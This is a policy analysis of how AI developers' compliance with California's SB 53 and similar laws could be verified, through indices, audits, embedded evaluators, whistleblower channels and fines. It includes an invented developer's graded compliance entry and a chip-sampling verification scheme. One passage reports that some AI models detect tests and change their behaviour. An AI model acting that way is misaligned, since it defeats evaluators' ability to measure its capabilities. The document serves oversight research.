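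The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on evidence covering 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received grades in the D range. The grades depend on the experts' views of good safety practice, which the statutes mostly let companies define for themselves.

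Neither edition could have measured compliance with SB 53, because both came out before it took effect. A newer edition wouldn't measure it directly either, because IBM's openness about its training data, for example, isn't evidence that it keeps its safety promises. A secretive company could meet every legal duty with a short framework and bare summaries, and still score badly.

The indices are still useful to an assessor. If a company publishes no account of a test that its framework promises, the transparency researchers may be the first to notice. The safety index can also help identify a framework too weak to be worth following, which a check for compliance alone would miss.

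### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor can examine records that are unavailable to the public or to anyone compiling an index. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits to check whether a developer followed its framework. The full report goes to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to the National Law Review. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex could have asked how many employees were using the model, what the Safety Advisory Group had seen and whether anyone had raised the disputed clause before release.

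SB 53 does not require outside audits. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had included them in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. In February 2026 he predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

An audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. Gallagher expects an auditor checking Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find it had complied, because the document is easy to satisfy. In the United States, by contrast, a separate board writes the standards for company accounts under the oversight of a federal regulator, so a company can't pass by choosing its own rules. Lawmakers may be too slow to write such standards for AI, but a specialist body could revise them more often.

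Another weakness is that a developer may choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid findings that would lose it next year's contract. In a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, private bodies would compete to develop oversight methods, but the government would license these bodies and decide what they had to achieve. An auditor that was too lenient could then lose its licence, even if the developer still paid it.

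*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four assurance levels to describe how thorough an audit is. It defines frontier AI audits as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The lowest level is a time-limited examination of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The scale would help readers because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week with selected documents to a year inside the company. Brundage has an interest in the adoption of these audits because he heads an institute that promotes them, but the distinction between levels is still useful.

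Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company while it develops its models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four pilot organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessment protocols cover secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They also include cooling-off periods, which can stop assessors from moving straight into jobs at the company they have just assessed.

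Such evaluators could catch a problem before release, while an annual auditor might not find it until months later. But OpenAI agreed to the arrangement voluntarily, and no state law requires it to continue. Another limit is that the evaluators assess safety, which only partly overlaps with legal compliance. They might find that a model is well controlled even though the company missed a deadline, or that it is dangerous even though the company fully followed a weak framework.

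### Employees who report problems

An employee may know months before any auditor arrives that a safeguard was switched off. Under SB 53, a large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally, and no frontier developer may retaliate against them for disclosures the law protects. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and courts may award attorneys' fees. Once the employee proves a violation on the balance of probabilities, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains.

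These rules protect only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the team that tests models for hacking ability would qualify. A data-centre engineer who noticed that monitoring was off might not, although California's general whistleblower law could still help. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. This matters because some of the people best placed to see a broken promise don't work on safety.

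Illinois will also require large developers to set up anonymous reporting channels. Some companies have their own procedures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a suspected breach and request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, though sensitive information may be limited. An employee could use that summary to compare the company's public account with the advice its leaders received.

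### False statements, fines and enforcement

SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a company that misread an unclear clause, but not one that claimed to have run a test it never ran. Illinois's ban on false statements takes effect in January 2027, a year before its framework requirement.

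| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| Illinois, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

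California can fine large developers that fail to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their framework, or that make a prohibited statement. Only the Attorney General can ask a court to impose the fine. Members of the public can't sue over these violations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

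The American maximums are small for such companies. A developer with revenue of 20 billion dollars a year, roughly Anthropic's reported level in early 2026, earns a million dollars in less than half an hour. Under the EU's rule, the same company could face a fine of 600 million dollars. A Californian court could impose several fines if it found several violations, but it would first have to decide whether a missing safeguard counts as one violation or as a new one for each model. Even a small fine would publicly establish that the company had broken a safety law, which might worry customers and investors more than the fine itself.

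California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, doesn't appear to have brought any public enforcement action under SB 53 by early December 2026. The main duties in New York and Illinois hadn't yet begun. In February, Bonta told Reuters that his office was building its own expertise in AI oversight, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. He also discussed an investigation of xAI, which concerned sexualised images produced by its chatbot, not catastrophic risk. The office won't disclose whether it is investigating a company, so the lack of a case doesn't show that it has examined and rejected the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

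## Drafting a public compliance report on AI developers

No government publishes an annual report that names AI developers and grades each one's compliance. California's yearly incident summary will be anonymous, and developers' reports on incidents and internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. Employees' reports to the state are also exempt, according to the California Legislature. Legislators who wanted named findings would have to pass a new law. They could borrow much of the structure of the US arms control report, and recent proposals in California would supply some of the evidence.

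### The Californian proposals

In their 2025 report for the governor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of their technology. They distinguished independent evaluators from contractors developers hire. They wanted the public to know how long evaluators had with a model before release, how much access they got, whether the developer paid them and whether it limited what they could disclose. A compliance report would need the same facts about every evaluation it relied on.

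*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study, covers the implementation of SB 53. Singer and his co-writers write that governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. They value SB 53 mainly because it produces evidence for later decisions, and they think California's early choices will influence how the state manages risk for years. They want California to strengthen its outside evaluation system, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

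California's newest proposals would go further by having the state set baseline standards for all developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would remedy a weakness of SB 53, under which each firm writes its own standards. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the proposals in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside companies and websites. He released them on 18 November.

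Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists other recommendations:

- The state would license auditors, and might assign them to developers instead of letting developers choose.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.
- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
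- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would be binding only if the legislature enacted it. Auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could also order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

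California has passed two laws on who may audit AI. Auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029, although Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to carry out some parts of the laws about a year early. The laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

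### Choices before the first edition

The Attorney General would be a poor choice of author. Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, so a bad grade from his office would look like part of the lawsuit. Intelligence agencies have relevant skills, and the Trump administration considered giving them a role in reviewing new models. But *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that a review staffed by intelligence officials and influenced by the industry would be no better than relying on company executives.

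An independent commission seems more suitable. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described an initiative that would create one in California and give it authority to regulate frontier AI companies. A commission that also regulates has a reason to report that its regulation is working, so its findings should require the agreement of another office, such as the State Auditor.

Finding independent staff would be hard. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 expert report, contributed to the Carnegie study and now works for Anthropic, one of the firms the commission would grade. California's new audit law bars auditors from assigning anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. The commission could adopt the same rule.

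The commission would also need power to demand test records, since SB 53 gives the state no routine right to them. In each entry, it should record whether a fact comes from the developer, an auditor, an employee or the government's own tests. Even auditors' statements have limits as evidence. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

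A calendar year is a sensible reporting period, with publication by the following 15 April. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At the cybersecurity rate, capabilities would double three times between the start of the reporting year and publication. By then, a description of a firm's best model would probably be out of date, though a finding that the firm missed a deadline would still be correct. The commission should therefore grade conduct, date any estimate of capability and announce urgent findings immediately.

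The commission could use the State Department's grades and add two more. "No breach found" would mean that the commission had checked a duty, had enough evidence to judge it, and found no breach. "Not assessed" would mean that it hadn't checked the duty or lacked the evidence to judge it. Unlike the department, the commission should state its standard of proof. To find a violation, it could require that a breach be more likely than not, as in most civil cases. Each grade should apply to one duty, with no overall score for the firm.

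Before publication, a developer should get the draft and 30 days to correct facts, identify secrets and write a short reply for the commission to print beside the finding. It shouldn't get a veto. Open questions should stay in later editions until the commission explains how the developer resolved them or why the original suspicion was mistaken.

If the commission missed its April deadline, the State Auditor could publish a substitute by 15 June, listing the documents each developer had to file and when it filed each one. The list requires little judgement, so the auditor could produce it quickly. The government then couldn't hide which documents were missing by delaying an embarrassing report.

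### An entry for an invented developer

Suppose the first edition covers 2027. Larkfield AI, an invented company, had revenue of $900 million in 2026. It has a frontier AI framework and has separately pledged to show outside auditors its safety test records. The commission's entry might read as follows.

#### Finding

| Point | Yardstick | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report published nine days late | SB 53 | Violation |
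| Test promised before release | SB 53, which requires Larkfield to follow its framework | Compliance concern |
| Auditor's access to test logs | Voluntary pledge | Non-adherence |
| Truth of Larkfield's statement about the test | SB 53's ban on false statements | Available evidence does not support a conclusion that Larkfield violated the ban |

#### Conduct

Larkfield trained its Lark-4 model from 8 January to 4 April 2027 and declared 3 × 10^26 operations. Its records show 100,000 chips running for 87 days. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, the declared total is about right.

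In the framework in force from 1 February, Larkfield promised to run a "Novice Protocol Test" before any release. In this test, people without laboratory training plan a virology procedure, some with the model's help and some without. Larkfield says it ran the test from 10 to 14 May. It released Lark-4 on 1 June and published the transparency report on 10 June. In that report, it said it had completed the test before release and that the model gave beginners limited help.

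An auditor spent 19 to 30 July at Larkfield, interviewed six employees and read a four-page summary of the results. Larkfield refused to show the auditor the test logs because they contained hazardous biological details.

#### Analysis

SB 53 applied to the release. Even if the chips had run at half the assumed speed, the total would have been 1.5 × 10^26 operations, still above the threshold.

Larkfield published its transparency report after the 1 June deadline. The deadline and the publication date are both public, and Larkfield accepts them, so this is a violation. Any fine may be lower because the delay was short, but the grade is the same.

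The auditor's interviews and the summary support Larkfield's account of the test, but all of that evidence comes from Larkfield. The transparency report was late, so it doesn't show that the test came before the release. But there is no direct evidence that Larkfield skipped or delayed the test. Because the facts are uncertain, this is a compliance concern.

Larkfield's refusal to show its logs to the auditor is non-adherence to its pledge, although no law required it to show them. The pledge covered all safety test records, with no exception for hazardous material, and Larkfield could have let the auditor read the logs in a secure room.

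Larkfield's statement about the test would be false if the test took place after 1 June. The commission can't determine this without the logs.

#### Efforts to resolve the matter and next steps

The commission asked for the logs on 6 December. Larkfield offered copies without time stamps, which couldn't settle the question. In its reply to the draft entry, Larkfield blamed the late report on a website fault and said releasing the logs could help attackers.

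The commission has ordered Larkfield to let a biosecurity specialist examine the time stamps and ten randomly chosen transcripts at its offices by 30 June 2028. If the test came before release, the commission will close the concern. If it came later or never took place, the commission will change the grade to a violation.

### How the yardstick affects the grades

The only firm finding of a legal violation in this entry is about the late report, which is probably the least dangerous of the four points. A newspaper that only counted violations would miss the question of whether Larkfield had tested for biological risk at all.

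The test is a legal matter only because Larkfield promised it in its legal framework. If Larkfield had promised the test only in a blog post, the grade would have been an adherence concern. Its refusal to give auditors access would have been a violation if it had promised that access in the framework. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their more demanding promises out of their legal frameworks. Mandatory state standards would reduce the benefit of doing so.

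### Countable and estimated quantities

The Larkfield entry grades what a company did. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can also measure the dangerous material itself, but the equivalent for AI would be a model's capability, which is much harder to measure.

| Quantity | How an outsider checks it | What can make the figure wrong | How long it stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Weighs and analyses it, then compares the result with the ledger | Measurement error, false records | Until someone moves the material |
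| Declared chemicals | Compares stocks with production and delivery records | Hidden batches, false records | For the period declared |
| Training computation | Multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time | Hidden chips, wrong assumptions about efficiency | Until someone trains the model further |
| Model capability | Gives the model sample tasks | Poor instructions, too little computing power, unrepresentative tasks | Until someone retrains the model or gives it new tools |

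The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that some AI models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. A poor test result may therefore underestimate what a model can do, and nobody knows by how much. The IAEA can use known measurement errors to calculate its chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, but AI evaluators have no comparable figure for the chance of missing a dangerous capability. Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score, and Charnock and colleagues warn that two of the benchmarks they recommend may be nearing that point.

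Training computation is the closest thing to a countable quantity, but it misses much of what affects a model's capability. Charnock and colleagues note that using more computing power during inference, when a model is answering, can raise its effective capability far beyond what its training would suggest. The training total stays the same whether Larkfield's customers give the model a few seconds to answer or several days. Better methods also reduce the computation a given capability requires. If they halved it every year, a developer could match Lark-4 two years later with 0.75 × 10^26 operations, which is below the legal threshold.

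A government can be given legal power to compel firms to hand over records, which is a large advantage over an international body monitoring states. The IAEA has repeatedly asked Iran to account for its uranium but can't force it to do so. California could give a commission the power to demand Larkfield's logs and ask a court to enforce the demand. Officials could then read the records of tests instead of inferring everything from outside, which would partly make up for the poorer measurements. This power is less effective against a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the country.

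### Declarations between states

If governments agreed to limit AI training, they would face the same problem as nuclear inspectors, because no court could force a foreign state to open its data centres. Nearly 30 countries have supported a statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), but the statement doesn't commit them to declare anything. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that states could make such agreements even if they distrust each other.

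Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out one of the more detailed schemes:

1. States track advanced AI chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know who owns them.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is processing.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights.
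4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and match the fingerprints to the transcripts. They rerun parts of the training to check that a transcript is genuine.

Suppose a state declares 200,000 chips as fast as Larkfield's and secretly uses some of them for a run of 10^26 operations. To finish in 87 days, it would need about 33,000 chips, or one in six. Inspectors who checked 17 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the state spread the run over a year, it would need only about 8,000 chips, and inspectors would have to check 74 for the same chance. These samples are small, but the calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the records on the chips.

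It also assumes that the state has declared all its chips. Inspecting a sample of declared chips would reveal nothing about a secret data centre, just as measuring declared plutonium reveals nothing about a secret store. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories because they use so much electricity, but a state could split its chips among smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes several largely independent checks, including monitoring devices attached to chips and programmes for whistleblowers, so a state would have to defeat more than one to cheat undetected.

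Such declarations would cover computation but not capability. They could show that a state had kept to a limit on training runs, but that state could still have a dangerous model.

### Objections and replies

American developers could argue that a duty to report violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Bommasani and colleagues write that, under legal precedent, a disclosure rule is more likely to survive if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty isn't "unduly burdensome", and less likely to survive if it requires "highly subjective" statements. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

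The commission's grades would be the government's own speech, so the objection applies mainly to what developers have to disclose. Larkfield's release date, test dates and number of chips are facts. Its opinion of whether Lark-4 poses a catastrophic risk is more debatable, so the risk summaries that SB 53 requires may be easier to challenge. Legislators could make a successful challenge less likely by requiring only records and results and leaving the judgement about risk to the commission. They should also make the developer's reply optional. A court might still decide that some test results are too controversial for the government to require their disclosure.

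Developers also worry about disclosing secrets. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing information that competitors already know and giving sensitive commercial details only to the government, provided it can keep them secure. But a commission with copies of every developer's biological test logs would be an obvious target for hackers. In the Larkfield entry, the commission therefore sends a specialist to the company's offices instead of collecting the transcripts.

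Developers may respond to a compliance report by producing better paperwork without making their models safer. Critics call this "transparency washing", and a compliance report based on documents alone would deserve the criticism. For example, Larkfield could earn a better grade next year just by publishing an equally vague report nine days earlier. Mandatory standards for the contents of developers' reports would help, as would a rule that an unresolved concern leads to a closer audit.

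The cost to developers should be modest, because they already produce much of this information for their own use. The government's costs could grow quickly with the number of models. Analysts expect about 30 models to exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The state would have to raise or replace the threshold as ordinary models passed it. The commission would also have to compete for staff with the companies it grades, and Hatheway writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. California's November proposals include a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing, and the state could pay for a report in a similar way.

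Political misuse is harder to prevent. A governor with national ambitions could press the commission to criticise an unpopular company or spare a donor. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Requiring a second office to agree would help, though a governor might influence both. Publishing the evidence and reasoning for each grade would protect better, because outsiders could compare similar cases. If Larkfield received a violation for publishing nine days late and a rival with the same delay received only a concern, the commission would have to explain the difference.
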